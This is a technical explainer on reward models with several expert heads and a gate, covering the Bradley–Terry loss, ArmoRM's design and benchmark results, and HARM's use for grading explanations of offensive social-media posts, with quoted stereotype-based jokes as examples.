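# Reward models with separate expert heads for offensive and non-offensive content

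## How a reward model with several heads works

A reward model gives an answer a numerical score. Developers of chat systems usually make one by replacing the last layer of a language model with a layer that outputs a number. They use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of answers, the reward model learns to give the preferred answer a higher score, and the developers train a language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers also use reward models on their own to grade text that another system has written.

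Most reward models apply one scoring function to every input. Some instead contain several small scoring functions, called expert heads or experts, and a gate (or router), a small network that sets the weight of each head for a given input. Vecchi, Britto and colleagues (2026), in *HARM*, built such a model to grade explanations of why a social-media post is or is not offensive, with one head for offensive posts and another for non-offensive ones.

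### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry loss

A reward model learns from preference pairs: two answers to the same input x, of which an annotator preferred one, y⁺, to the other, y⁻. The annotator supplies only the order, never a score. To get from orders to scores, developers mostly rely on a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things from paired comparisons. It turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

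P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(m), where m = r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) and σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

Here r is the reward model's score, m is the margin, and σ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, a margin of 1 gives 0.73, and a margin of 2 gives 0.88. Training adjusts the model to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising the Bradley–Terry loss, averaged over all pairs:

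L = −log σ(m)

With natural logarithms, a pair with a margin of 0 has a loss of 0.693. The loss falls to 0.127 at a margin of 2 and rises to 2.127 at a margin of −2, where the model scores the wrong answer well above the right one. A confident mistake therefore raises the loss about two and a half times as much as a confident success lowers it. Accuracy, the other common measure, is the share of pairs with a positive margin, regardless of its size. A change to a reward model can therefore raise accuracy while worsening the loss, as the example further down shows.

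The loss depends only on the margin between the two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both scores doesn't change it. A term that depends only on the prompt therefore has no effect on which answer scores higher.

### Several heads and a gate

Jacobs, Jordan and colleagues (1991) introduced the underlying design in *Adaptive Mixtures of Local Experts*. Their training procedure divided a vowel-recognition task into subtasks that very simple networks could solve. The design was meant to reduce interference between subtasks. Nowlan and Hinton (1991) observed in *Evaluation of Adaptive Mixtures of Competing Experts* that when one network has to perform different subtasks on different occasions, what it learns for one disturbs what it has learnt for another, and it learns slowly and generalises poorly. If the cases fall into natural groups, each expert can take one group, and a gate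 can decide which expert to use.

In a reward model with K heads, head k gives the answer a score rₖ(x, y) and the gate gives that head a weight pₖ(x). The weights are never negative and sum to 1. The final reward is the weighted average:

r(x, y) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · rₖ(x, y)

The heads and the gate are small. In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, for example, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) added linear heads and a gate with one hidden layer to a large reward model whose parameters they kept frozen.

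A gate normally computes one number per head and applies a softmax, which exponentiates the numbers and divides each result by their total. With two heads, this is a logistic function of the difference between the two numbers. Jordan and Jacobs (1993), in *Hierarchical Mixtures of Experts and the EM Algorithm*, described how large gate parameters make the gate act almost like a switch, while small ones let both heads contribute on both sides of the boundary. When the parameters are zero, every input gets the same fixed average of the heads. Routing is soft when the final reward blends all heads by weight, and hard when each input goes to only one head or model, so that every weight is 0 or 1.

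Soft routing leaves a choice of where to apply the Bradley–Terry formula. One can blend the scores and then compute a probability from the blended margin. Or one can compute a probability from each head's own margin mₖ and blend the probabilities:

P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = Σₖ pₖ(x) · σ(mₖ)

A reward model with several heads can blend either the heads' scores or their preference probabilities. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) calls the second method the mixture-of-Bradley–Terry model. It assumes that a hidden random draw picks one head to decide each comparison. The two methods are equivalent under hard routing, but under soft routing they train the heads differently. Suppose the gate splits its weight evenly and one head has a margin of 2 on some pair while the other has −2. Blending the scores gives a margin of 0, and training pushes both heads equally in the same direction.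 If the probabilities are blended instead, the mistaken head receives only about an eighth of the push it would get as the only head, because the other head already accounts for the pair. The gate also moves weight towards the head that was right. This loss allows the heads to disagree, though it does not guarantee that they will.

### What the gate reads

A gate needs its own input, and the choice of input affects how it divides cases among the experts. In Nowlan and Hinton's experiments, the experts received only the frequencies that characterise a vowel. When the gate received those same frequencies, it divided the cases by tongue position. When it received the speaker's identity, it divided them roughly by whether the speaker was a man, a woman or a child.

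Reward models mainly use two types of gate. A prompt-conditioned gate takes only the input x, so both answers in a pair get the same weights. Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) used one in their reward model ArmoRM, described in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They argued that fixed weights are too rigid, because safety should count heavily for a prompt that could easily draw out a harmful answer and much less for a request for help with mathematics. A response-conditioned gate, such as HARM's, also takes the answer it is scoring, so the two answers can get different weights. Either type can also be supervised, meaning that developers train it with category labels ("this post is offensive") in addition to preference pairs.

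With a prompt-conditioned gate the margin has a simple form. Subtract the reward of y⁻ from that of y⁺, and since pₖ(x) is the same in both sums, it factors out:

m = Σₖ pₖ(x) · [rₖ(x, y⁺) − rₖ(x, y⁻)] = Σₖ pₖ(x) · mₖ

The model's margin is the weighted sum of the heads' margins. Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Routing Weights*, use the terms of this sum to interpret the heads. The size of a head's term shows how strongly the head separates the two answers in the final reward, and its sign shows which answer the head favours. The model's margin always lies between the smallest and largest of the heads' margins, so if every head ranks y⁺ higher, the model does too. If a head scores every answer ten points too high, the margin doesn't change, because the extra points cancel.

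A response-conditioned gate loses both guarantees. Suppose head 1 scores answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, while head 2 scores them at 1 and 0. Both heads prefer A by one point. If the gate puts 0.9 of the weight on head 2 for A and 0.9 on head 1 for B, then A scores 0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.4 and B scores 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 0 = 3.6. B wins by 2.2 points, even though both heads rank A higher. The gate in effect acts as a scorer, giving higher rewards to answers it assigns to the head whose scores are generally higher. Conditioning on the response is sometimes useful, since the answer may contain evidence about the input that the gate would otherwise miss. It also makes the weights harder to interpret, because they no longer describe the input alone.

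### A feature that should change sign

Offensive content is a good test of a reward model with several heads because the same feature of an explanation can be a merit on one post and a fault on another. Explanatory fidelity is how accurately an explanation says what is or is not offensive in a post, and why. In one post from HARM's data, the joke is that paracetamol is white because "they work", which relies on the stereotype that Black people do not work. A language model that had only the text of the post explained it as a play on words about an effective medicine, unlikely to offend anyone. An explanation that names the stereotype is plainly better. But if a joke is about a printer that jams whenever its owner is late, an explanation that names a stereotype has made one up, and it is better to say that the joke targets nobody. Vecchi and colleagues covered both errors in their instructions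 to people ranking explanations, which said that a less faithful explanation may overlook the main issue or bring in unsupported details.

In a simplified example, an explanation has a single feature f, which is 1 if it names a stereotype and 0 if it does not. Answer A names a stereotype and answer B does not. Annotators prefer A for offensive posts and B for harmless posts, and the data contain equal numbers of the two kinds of post.

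A single linear head computes r = w · f with weight w, so A's margin over B is w on every post. If w is positive, the head is right on all the offensive posts and wrong on all the harmless ones. If w is negative, the reverse is true. Accuracy is 50% either way. The average loss is lowest at w = 0, where the head gives each response a 50% chance of being preferred and the loss is 0.693. More data would not improve the accuracy or the loss.

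A model with two heads might have a weight of +2 on the feature in the offensive head and −2 in the non-offensive head, with a gate that assigns 0.9 to the head matching its classification of the post and 0.1 to the other. On an offensive post that the gate classifies correctly, A's margin is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × (−2) = 1.6, which gives the recorded preference a probability of 0.83. On a correctly classified harmless post, A's margin is −1.6, so B leads by 1.6 and the probability is again 0.83. When the gate misclassifies a post, the preferred answer has a margin of −1.6 and a probability of 0.17.

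Accuracy therefore equals the share q of posts on which the gate is right, and it exceeds the single head's accuracy when q is above one half. The loss on a pair is 0.184 when the gate is right and 1.784 when it is wrong, so the average loss is 1.784 − 1.6q. This is lower than the single head's loss of 0.693 only when q exceeds about 0.68.

| Share of posts on which the gate is right | Accuracy | Average loss |
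|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.98 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.82 |
| 70% | 70% | 0.66 |
| 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.34 |
| Single linear head, no gate | 50% | 0.69 |

When the gate is right between 50% and 68% of the time, the two-headed model picks the better answer more often than the single head but still has the worse loss, because it is as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. Hard routing, which uses weights of 1 and 0, makes the margins ±2 and moves the break-even point to about 72%. These thresholds apply to heads whose weights are fixed. If training can adjust the heads to a mediocre gate, it will shrink the margins until the model's confidence matches the gate's reliability, and then any gate that is right more than half the time helps a little. With a gate that is right 60% of the time, the best margin is about 0.4 and the loss is 0.673, slightly below that of a coin flip.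 The thresholds matter when the heads were trained with a good gate and the model is then used on posts unlike those the gate learned from.

The example also shows that a gate needs information about the post. If the gate were response-conditioned and used only the feature f, it would send A, which names a stereotype, to the +2 head on every post. A would then score 1.6 and B would score 0 regardless of the post, and accuracy would fall back to 50%. HARM's gate can get information about the post because the scores it uses come from a model that receives both the post and the explanation.

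Real preferences are less neat than this. In a human check of 200 items, Vecchi and colleagues had annotators compare explanations a language model wrote when given the stereotype with explanations it wrote when told only whether the post was offensive. Annotators preferred the former in 59% of the offensive cases and 52% of the harmless ones. The preference weakens on harmless posts but does not reverse, though those posts also lacked written stereotype annotations, so the comparison is a weak test of how much an invented stereotype hurts. If the preference only weakens, a single head with a small positive weight on this feature is already right as often as any routed model using this feature alone, because annotators are almost evenly split on harmless posts. Routing could then improve the loss by making the model less confident on those posts, but it would not improve accuracy.

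### Why extra heads may not help

Nothing in the example requires two heads. What defeats the single head is that it is linear. Giving it a second feature s, equal to +1 for offensive posts and −1 for harmless ones, does not rescue it, because s is the same for both answers and drops out of the margin. The model needs the product of f and s, and a small nonlinear network can supply that. With two hidden units that pass positive values and block negative ones, the score

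r = 2 · max(0, f + s − 1) − 2 · max(0, f − s − 1)

puts A ahead by 2 on offensive posts and B ahead by 2 on harmless ones. Those are the margins of two heads under perfect hard routing. A fair test of expert heads therefore has to include a nonlinear single head as a rival, and Vecchi and colleagues did train one.

A network may fail to learn a rule in training even though it can represent it, and Nowlan and Hinton's old vowel experiments are evidence of this. They compared mixtures of experts with single networks on recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers, holding out some speakers for the test. Given only the vowel frequencies, the mixture misclassified 15.1% of the test cases and the single network 23.3%. Given the speaker's category (man, woman or child) and frequency range as well, they misclassified 6.2% and 16.1%. Overfitting does not explain the gap, since the single networks did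 worse on their own training data than the mixtures did on new speakers. However, the networks were tiny and trained with 1991 methods, and the mixtures started out with more parameters. The result shows that dividing the work among experts can make a rule easier to learn, but it is weak evidence about whether a modern reward model, whose frozen features already encode a great deal about the post, has trouble learning such a rule.

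Jordan and Jacobs note that splitting the data can bring each part of a model closer to the truth on average (lower bias) but generally makes the estimates noisier (higher variance). If hard routing sends half the pairs to each of two linear heads, each head estimates its weights from half the data, and the standard errors grow by roughly 40%. Unequal categories make this worse. If one pair in twenty concerns an offensive post, the head for offensive posts learns from a twentieth of the data, even though it may be the head people care about most.

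Soft routing eases the problem because, as Jordan and Jacobs point out, data in one region still influence the parameters of neighbouring regions. When training uses the blended score, a head with a weight of 0.1 still learns from a pair, but only a ninth as strongly as a head with a weight of 0.9. This helps with most features, since an explanation should be coherent and correct whether or not the post is offensive. But when a feature should raise the score for one kind of post and lower it for the other, data from one kind push the other kind's head in the wrong direction.

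The last difficulty is that the heads may never separate. If the gate starts with equal weights and training uses the blended score, each pair changes every head in the same way, so the heads differ only in their random starting values. Changing the loss doesn't always fix this. Wang and colleagues found in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* that conventionally trained heads came out nearly alike even with the loss that blends probabilities. Once the heads are identical, the gate has no effect, because a weighted average of equal scores is the same whatever the weights.

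A gate can sort its inputs well even if the heads behind it all do the same thing. Routing specialisation means that each head receives a recognisable kind of input, and one can check this by looking at the gate's weights. Functional specialisation means that each head judges its own kind of input better than the other heads do. The gate's weights show where each head is used, not how it ranks answers, so testing for functional specialisation requires running each head alone on the same pairs and comparing their accuracy.

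## ArmoRM: nineteen labelled scores and a gate that reads the prompt

Vecchi and colleagues built HARM on ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang and colleagues released in 2024. ArmoRM also has several heads and a gate, but its developers assigned each of its 19 heads a named rating to predict, such as honesty, verbosity or safety. They trained the heads before the gate. They wanted people to be able to inspect and correct the reward model. For example, a user could see that an answer scored highly mostly because of its length and reduce the weight on length.

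### Stage one: nineteen ratings

Wang and colleagues started from a reward model, a version of Meta's Llama-3 8B that already had Bradley–Terry training. They froze it and replaced its output layer with new heads. For a prompt and an answer, the frozen network produces 4,096 numbers, its hidden state at the last token. Each head computes a weighted sum of those numbers, using its own weights. Ordinary linear regression finds the weights that bring each head's output closest to the recorded ratings.

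The ratings come from eight datasets and are absolute, meaning each answer has its own mark on a scale. Converting them into preference pairs would lose information, because marks of 1 and 5 yield the same preference as marks of 2 and 3.

| Dataset | Size | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 35,000 | helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity, verbosity |
| UltraFeedback | 240,000 | overall score, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness |
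| BeaverTails-30k | 30,000 | is safe |
| CodeUltraFeedback | 50,000 | code complexity, style, explanation, instruction following, readability |
| Prometheus | 200,000 | Prometheus score |
| Argilla-Capybara | 15,000 | overall quality |
| Argilla-OpenOrca | 13,000 | judge-model score |
| Argilla-Math-Preferences | 2,400 | none of its own; adds to UltraFeedback's instruction following |

Wang and colleagues rescaled all the ratings to run from 0 to 1. BeaverTails has only true-or-false labels, so a safe answer counts as 1 and an unsafe one as 0. Most answers have ratings from only one dataset. Because the regression skips missing ratings and the network underneath is frozen, the heads do not affect one another in training. The safety head learns only from BeaverTails, which is about a twentieth of the rated data, so its scores for other kinds of text are extrapolations.

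Each ArmoRM head has its own training target, which keeps the heads from becoming nearly alike, as they can when trained on one shared loss. The heads still don't necessarily measure 19 different things. Wang and colleagues deliberately kept near-duplicate scores because different judges had applied different rubrics. For example, 200 people in the United States marked helpfulness for HelpSteer, while GPT-4 marked it for UltraFeedback.

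### The correction for verbosity

Most of the 19 scores rise with the length of the answer. A weighted average with no negative weights would therefore favour long answers whatever the weights were. To prevent this, Wang and colleagues subtract a multiple of the verbosity head's score v from every head's score:

r′ₖ = rₖ − λₖ · v

They choose each λₖ so that the corrected score has zero rank correlation with verbosity across the UltraFeedback data. Suppose λ is 0.3 for helpfulness. A long answer with a helpfulness score of 0.80 and a verbosity score of 0.90 gets a corrected score of 0.53. A short answer with scores of 0.75 and 0.40 gets 0.63, so it now ranks higher.

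Putting the corrected scores into the weighted average gives

R = Σₖ gₖ(x) · rₖ − [Σₖ gₖ(x) · λₖ] · v

where gₖ(x) is the gate's weight for head k. The correction thus gives verbosity a negative weight of its own, and the final coefficients no longer sum to 1. The λ values are constants, and Wang and colleagues fitted them on one dataset. On data where length and quality are related differently, some length bias may remain, or the correction may penalise a long answer that needed its length, such as a full proof.

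### Stage two: the gate

The gate's input is the frozen network's hidden state at the end of the prompt, before the answer begins. From there it runs through three hidden layers of 1,024 units each and a softmax that produces 19 weights. That comes to roughly 6.3 million parameters, about 80 times as many as the heads have between them. Wang and colleagues trained the gate on roughly a million preference pairs from ten datasets while keeping everything else fixed, which took less than ten minutes on one graphics card. The loss was Bradley–Terry with one addition, a learned multiplier β:

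P(y⁺ preferred to y⁻) = σ(β · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)])

The multiplier β scales up the differences between answers, which are small because the heads predict scores between 0 and 1. At β's starting value of 100, a difference of 0.02 becomes a margin of 2 and a preference probability of 0.88. The multiplier doesn't change which answer scores higher.

Wang and colleagues wanted the gate to weight safety heavily for risky prompts and lightly for mathematics, but nothing in the training enforces this. ArmoRM's heads are trained on labelled scores, while the gate gets no labels for dangerous prompts and learns only from which answer people preferred. Wang and colleagues published no breakdown of the weights by type of prompt, so it is unclear whether the gate does raise the safety weight on dangerous ones.

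This design has two limits. The gate's only input is the prompt, so a harmful answer to an innocent question is scored with the weights for an innocent question. Also, for any one prompt, the weighted sum of the 19 linear heads is itself a single linear head. The gate can change the mixture from prompt to prompt, but it cannot reward a quality that none of the heads measures.

### The 2024 scores and the gate's share of them

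Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM on RewardBench, then the standard test for reward models. The overall score averages accuracy in five categories, with the older "prior sets" at half weight (*RewardBench*, 2024). ArmoRM scored 89.0 overall, against 83.6 for the Bradley–Terry model it started from, and 92.2 against 87.8 on safety.

Wang and colleagues credited these gains to the heads and the gate together. The first version of their paper, from June 2024, has no experiment that separates the two, so readers could not tell whether the gate had contributed. The version they published later that year at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, adds a comparison with a model that keeps the same heads and verbosity correction but replaces the gate with one learned set of weights for all prompts.

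| Category | Bradley–Terry starting model | ArmoRM, one set of weights | ArmoRM, gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 83.6 | 84.9 | 89.0 |
| Chat | 99.4 | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 62.3 | 76.8 |
| Safety | 87.8 | 90.2 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 92.5 | 97.3 |
| Prior sets | 74.9 | 75.3 | 74.3 |

Of the 5.4-point overall gain, 1.3 points came with the heads and 4.1 with the gate. Most of the gate's gain came from Chat Hard, a set of chat pairs designed to be difficult, which rose by 14.5 points and accounts for about 3.2 of the 4.1. The argument for the gate would predict gains elsewhere. Safety rose by 2.0 points with the gate, less than the 2.4 it had gained from the heads with fixed weights. Wang and colleagues treat gaps of under three points as roughly a tie, and by that standard the gate made no real difference to safety. Ordinary chat fell by 2.5 points.

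The comparison fairly tests prompt-dependent weights against fixed ones, but it uses only one benchmark and the scores have no error estimates. It also omits a single nonlinear head on the same frozen features, which a routed model should beat too. The gate makes ArmoRM nonlinear in the prompt, and a plain network with a few million parameters might have gained the same 14 points on Chat Hard.

### Later benchmarks

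ArmoRM later lost its lead, and by September 2025 it ranked 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard, according to *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026). That rank does not fully describe its performance, however. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) gives two sets of scores averaged over five benchmarks, and in both ArmoRM is within 0.003 of Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, an earlier version of the model ranked 11th on the leaderboard.

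Reward models have also scored much lower on tests harder than RewardBench. *RM-Bench* (2024), which concentrates on subtle errors and misleading style, reports that the Bradley–Terry model from which ArmoRM took its frozen layers scored 43.3% on the hardest pairs, worse than guessing. In *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), models had to pick the one correct answer out of four, mostly on new prompts from real users, and leading models scored 20 or more points lower than on the original.

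ArmoRM is not among the top models that Malik and colleagues list, but a close relative is. URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B adds heads for several rated qualities and a trained gate like ArmoRM's to Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B. It scored 73.9 overall, against 73.1 for the original Skywork model, but was slightly worse on safety, at 91.8 against 93.3. Another model of the same size had the best overall score, 84.1. The comparison with Skywork doesn't separate the gate's effect from that of the heads, but together they added less than a point, whereas ArmoRM had gained more than five on the older test.

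### Do the heads measure what their labels say?

The labels matter outside ArmoRM because researchers use individual heads as training targets. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) trained a small language model on mixtures of two ArmoRM heads, drawn from objectives such as honesty, verbosity and safety, and then graded the result with five of the heads. If the honesty head tracks something other than honesty, an experiment that uses it will train for and measure that other quality instead.

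In the documentation for the released model, Wang and colleagues run it on a request for synonyms of "beautiful". The five HelpSteer heads are fairly accurate, with every score within about 0.7 of the human mark on a scale of 0 to 4. But the largest coefficient for this prompt, 0.20, belongs to code complexity, a head trained on ratings of computer programs, even though the answer is a list of adjectives with no code. Verbosity has the next largest in magnitude, −0.11. The gate probably learned to use any head whose score helped to predict preferences, whatever the head's name. If so, a large weight on "code complexity" explains very little about why an answer won.

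An unsigned audit posted to an online forum in 2026 tested each head separately. The forum automatically rejected the post under a rule against text written with a language model, so its results are unreviewed and need checking. A head passed if it ranked the preferred answer higher in at least 65% of pairs, with a clear and statistically significant gap. On RewardBench, 17 of the 19 heads passed. On pairs from HelpSteer2, a successor to one of ArmoRM's training sets, 18 passed. Only one passed on 800 pairs from hh-rlhf, in which people had chosen the more helpful or the less harmful answer.

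Those counts are weaker evidence about the labels than they seem. An accurate verbosity head should fail on pairs where people did not care about length, and 19 heads that all measured general quality would all pass on RewardBench even though their labels were wrong. The audit's better test used pairs whose human ratings differed on one quality and were close on the others. The verbosity head ranked 95% of the verbosity pairs correctly, which is good evidence for that label. The helpfulness head ranked only 67% of the helpfulness pairs correctly, and the head that the auditor called "safety" did better, at 71%.

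Even that last result is hard to use, because the auditor's list of heads includes "engagement", "relevance", "depth" and "harmlessness", none of which are in the list from ArmoRM's developers. The auditor's "safety" head may therefore be a different head under the wrong name. The counts don't depend on the names, so they still hold, but the findings about safety are unreliable.

Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) is signed and better documented, though it approaches the question from inside the network. Nadaf ranked ArmoRM's components by how much each adds to the reward, and compared the top ten for pairs about helpfulness, safety, correctness and verbosity. Any two of these lists shared six to eight components. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, the later version of the Skywork model, which has a single score, any two lists shared nine or ten. This fits the idea that ArmoRM draws on partly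 different information for different qualities. It is not evidence about the gate, because Nadaf's software by default replaces the gated reward with a plain average of the 19 heads. A high rank also doesn't mean that a component matters. When Nadaf swapped components' activity between the better and the worse answer, the effect on ArmoRM's reward was almost unrelated to the ranking (an average correlation of −0.03), although this check used only one pair per quality.

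Safety is the most relevant label for offensive content, but the evidence here is about ArmoRM's final score. Ghazaryan and Dönmez (2026), in *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased*, tested five strong reward models on 1,183 pairs of safe and unsafe answers. ArmoRM chose the safe answer 84.8% of the time, compared with 92.2% for the best of the five. Its weakest category was discrimination, at 76.4%. Four of the five models did worst in that category, so the weakness is not specific to ArmoRM's design. The category has 161 pairs, so ArmoRM's figure could be off by about six points either way.

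Ghazaryan and Dönmez also had the models choose between a stereotypical sentence and one that goes against the stereotype. On gender, ArmoRM preferred the stereotype in about two thirds of 242 pairs, the strongest preference of the five models. Yet it was almost perfectly neutral on a different test, which swaps "he" and "she" in otherwise identical sentences about jobs. A reward model can evidently treat men and women alike in such sentences and still favour stereotypes. Grading an explanation of a hateful joke is harder, because the model has to reward the answer that names the stereotype without endorsing it. Vecchi and colleagues found that ArmoRM did this poorly.

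## The task HARM was built for: judging explanations of offensive posts

HARM grades explanations of why a post is or is not offensive, whereas ArmoRM grades chatbot answers in general. Vecchi and colleagues presented HARM in March 2026 in the Findings of EACL, the conference of the European chapter of the Association for Computational Linguistics. They have content moderation in mind, where a good explanation can show people why a system flagged a post. So far they have used HARM only to grade existing explanations, and they caution that using it to train a model to write better ones may raise new safety problems.

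Written explanations matter most when a post contains no offensive word. In one post from Vecchi and colleagues' data, the writer has painted a computer black to make it run faster, and now it doesn't work. The joke relies on two stereotypes about Black people, one about running and one about work, and a reader couldn't learn that from highlighted words. Seven of the ten earlier datasets that Vecchi and colleagues reviewed explain offensiveness mainly by highlighting words.

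### Three explanations of each post

The posts come from the Social Bias Inference Corpus (SBIC), which Maarten Sap and colleagues released in 2020. It holds about 45,000 posts from Twitter, Reddit, the social network Gab and extremist forums. Crowd workers judged whether each post was offensive, and for many posts also wrote down the target group and what the post implied about it. Vecchi and colleagues kept 30,899 posts, about half of them offensive. They count a post as offensive if its label, which runs from 0 to 1, is at least 0.5.

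Four language models then explained every post three times: Alibaba's Qwen3-14B, Microsoft's Phi-4, the Technology Innovation Institute's Falcon3-10B and Google's Gemma 3 27B. The three explanations, called tiers, differ in what the model knew when it wrote them:

- For Tier 1, the model saw only the post.
- For Tier 2, it also saw a line stating whether the post was offensive.
- For Tier 3, it also saw the target group, the group's category and the stereotype, as the crowd workers had recorded them.

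That makes 30,899 × 4 × 3 = 370,788 explanations, which form the SBIC-Explain dataset. The request was otherwise the same each time, and the models always output the most likely next word, so random variation cannot account for the differences between tiers.

Telling a model that a post is offensive without saying why pushes it to find a reason, which may be wrong. Given only the computer joke, Gemma called it harmless and self-deprecating. Told that the joke was offensive but not why, it guessed that the joke belittled people with technical knowledge and spread misinformation about computers. When given the two stereotypes, it explained both. Falcon made the same kind of mistake on a joke about a coal miner who forgets to shower and then gets into Harvard. Told only that the joke was offensive, it objected that the joke belittled a rigorous admissions process.

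For non-offensive posts, Tier 3 adds little to Tier 2, because SBIC has no written stereotypes for them. (The paper also says that the dataset includes only posts with a stereotype annotation, which cannot be true of this half.)

### The preference rule

Vecchi and colleagues used a fixed rule, not human rankings, to derive preference pairs from the tiers of the 370,788 explanations. For an offensive post, Tier 3 is preferred to Tier 2 and Tier 2 to Tier 1, because they reasoned that an explanation needs the stereotype. For a non-offensive post, Tiers 2 and 3 are equal and both are preferred to Tier 1, because a model that hasn't seen the label may call a harmless post offensive. Each pair compares two explanations of the same post by the same model.

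The preferred answer in each pair is therefore the one whose writer had more information, whether or not its explanation is better. HARM's developers trained it on these pairs and used the same rule to test both HARM and the models they compared it with.

### How existing scorers did

ArmoRM's rankings matched the rule on 62% of pairs comparing Tier 2 with Tier 1, 49% of pairs comparing Tier 3 with Tier 1, and 28% of pairs comparing Tier 3 with Tier 2. The figures for URM-LLaMa-3.1-8B, a close relative of ArmoRM, were 58%, 44% and 23%. Guessing would give 50%, so ArmoRM usually ranked Tier 3 and Tier 2 in the opposite order to the rule.

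ArmoRM had trouble only with offensive posts. It agreed with the rule 66% of the time on non-offensive posts and 39% of the time on offensive ones. The overall 49% for Tier 3 over Tier 1 is an average of 64% on non-offensive posts and 34% on offensive ones.

ArmoRM may give lower scores to text that spells out a stereotype, or higher scores to lenient verdicts. Either could explain the low scores, and comparing the tiers doesn't separate them. For the four offensive posts where Vecchi and colleagues print all three explanations, the Tier 1 explanation more or less clears the post and the Tier 3 explanation condemns it. ArmoRM scored Tier 1 highest and Tier 3 lowest for all four.

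A second experiment comes closer to separating the two. The researchers rewrote Tier 3 explanations by hand to remove the references to stereotypes, while still describing the post as offensive or potentially offensive. ArmoRM's rewards rose by 37% on average, but a percentage is an awkward measure here because a reward has no natural zero. For the computer joke, rewriting Phi-4's explanation raised its reward from 0.0015 to 0.0295, an increase of more than 1,700%. For a joke about an Ethiopian athlete, the reward rose from 0.078 to 0.122, which is a larger absolute gain but an increase of only 56%.

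The four published rewrites score 0.02 to 0.04 higher than the originals. Those are large gains for ArmoRM, whose multiplier turns even a small lead into a strong preference. But the rewriting changed more than the stereotypes. The explanation of the computer joke shrank from about 115 words to about 45, and ArmoRM penalizes verbosity, so its score may have risen only because the text is shorter. The new versions are also more tentative, with phrases like "may be considered offensive".

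In one of the four cases, the sanitised explanation seems to deserve its higher reward. A Hmong American writer describes a post-office clerk who pushed them to take Chinese New Year stamps when they had asked for a different kind. According to the Tier 3 explanation, the post spreads the stereotype that Asian people do not assimilate, but the writer is complaining about being stereotyped this way. The sanitised explanation describes a personal encounter that may involve cultural assumptions, which is closer to what happened.

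Vecchi and colleagues also correlated rewards with the output of automatic detectors of offensive language and negative sentiment. ArmoRM's reward for Tier 3 explanations had a correlation of 0.45 with how inoffensive their wording was, but it also had a correlation of 0.39 with how inoffensive the post was. Both explanations in a pair are about the same post, so much of the first correlation may come from differences between posts, and those differences don't affect which explanation wins.

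### Language models as judges, and the problem of ties

The third kind of scorer was a language model that graded each explanation for faithfulness and clarity with a whole number from 1 to 5. The four models that had written the explanations served as judges. On average, they agreed with the rule on only 19% of pairs for Tier 2 over Tier 1, 18% for Tier 3 over Tier 1, and 11% for Tier 3 over Tier 2.

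Those figures look far worse than ArmoRM's at least partly because Vecchi and colleagues counted a tie as a failure, and a five-point scale produces many ties. A judge scoring at random from 1 to 5 would give both explanations the same score 20% of the time and score the right one higher only 40% of the time. Judges that give most explanations a 4 or a 5 tie far more often. An accuracy of 11% could mean that the judges scored the wrong explanation higher in 89% of pairs, or that they gave equal scores in most of them. A fair comparison would report ties separately or count each as half right.

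Other results make a strong aversion to stereotypes less likely. The judges' scores correlated only weakly with how offensive the explanations sounded (0.13, compared with 0.45 for ArmoRM). *Deconstructing Stereotypes* (2026) used language-model judges to score replies that argue against hateful messages, and the scores rose when the writing model had information about the stereotype. For Spanish replies by one Llama model, the average rose from 3.70 with the hateful message alone to 4.72 with the fullest information. Those averages cover six qualities and three judges, so ties matter much less. Rebutting a hateful message differs from explaining it, but the result shows that such judges can give higher scores to text that deals with a stereotype directly.

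### Offensive words and group names in other reward models

There is independent evidence that reward models give low scores to words an explanation of hate speech may need. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) tested ten open reward models, including ArmoRM. Each model scored every word and word fragment in its vocabulary, 128,000 or 256,000 in total, as a reply to a prompt asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. In one model, slurs and words for violence scored lowest, while in another the lowest scores went mostly to scraps of computer code. In both, plain words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals" or "blacks", also scored near the bottom.

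A low score for a slur is reasonable when the question asks for the greatest thing ever, so the researchers looked for a human baseline. They used a website where more than 12,000 people had compared pairs drawn from about 7,500 people, things and ideas. "Black people" ranked around 200th among the human voters and 6,591st on average in the ten reward models. The voters were not a representative sample and may not have answered sincerely, but sampling is unlikely to explain such a large gap. In one model, a search for the lowest-scoring short replies also turned up "Jews", both when the question asked for the greatest thing and when it asked for the worst, so the word probably lowers the score whatever the question.

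Christian and colleagues suggest that harmlessness training is the cause. Group names appear often in the rejected answers and rarely in the preferred ones, so the reward model learns to penalize the name itself. If they are right, an explanation that names the group a joke targets starts at a disadvantage. However, the experiment used replies of only a word or a few words, so it cannot show how much naming a group lowers the score of a paragraph that condemns a stereotype.

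A reward model that gives lower scores to text naming groups can still favour stereotypes about them. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested seven reward models, not including ArmoRM, on questions with a stereotyped answer, an answer against the stereotype and a neutral or irrelevant one. Some models gave the stereotyped answer the highest reward, although the stereotypes they favoured varied. ArmoRM also preferred gender-stereotyped sentences in Ghazaryan and Dönmez's tests.

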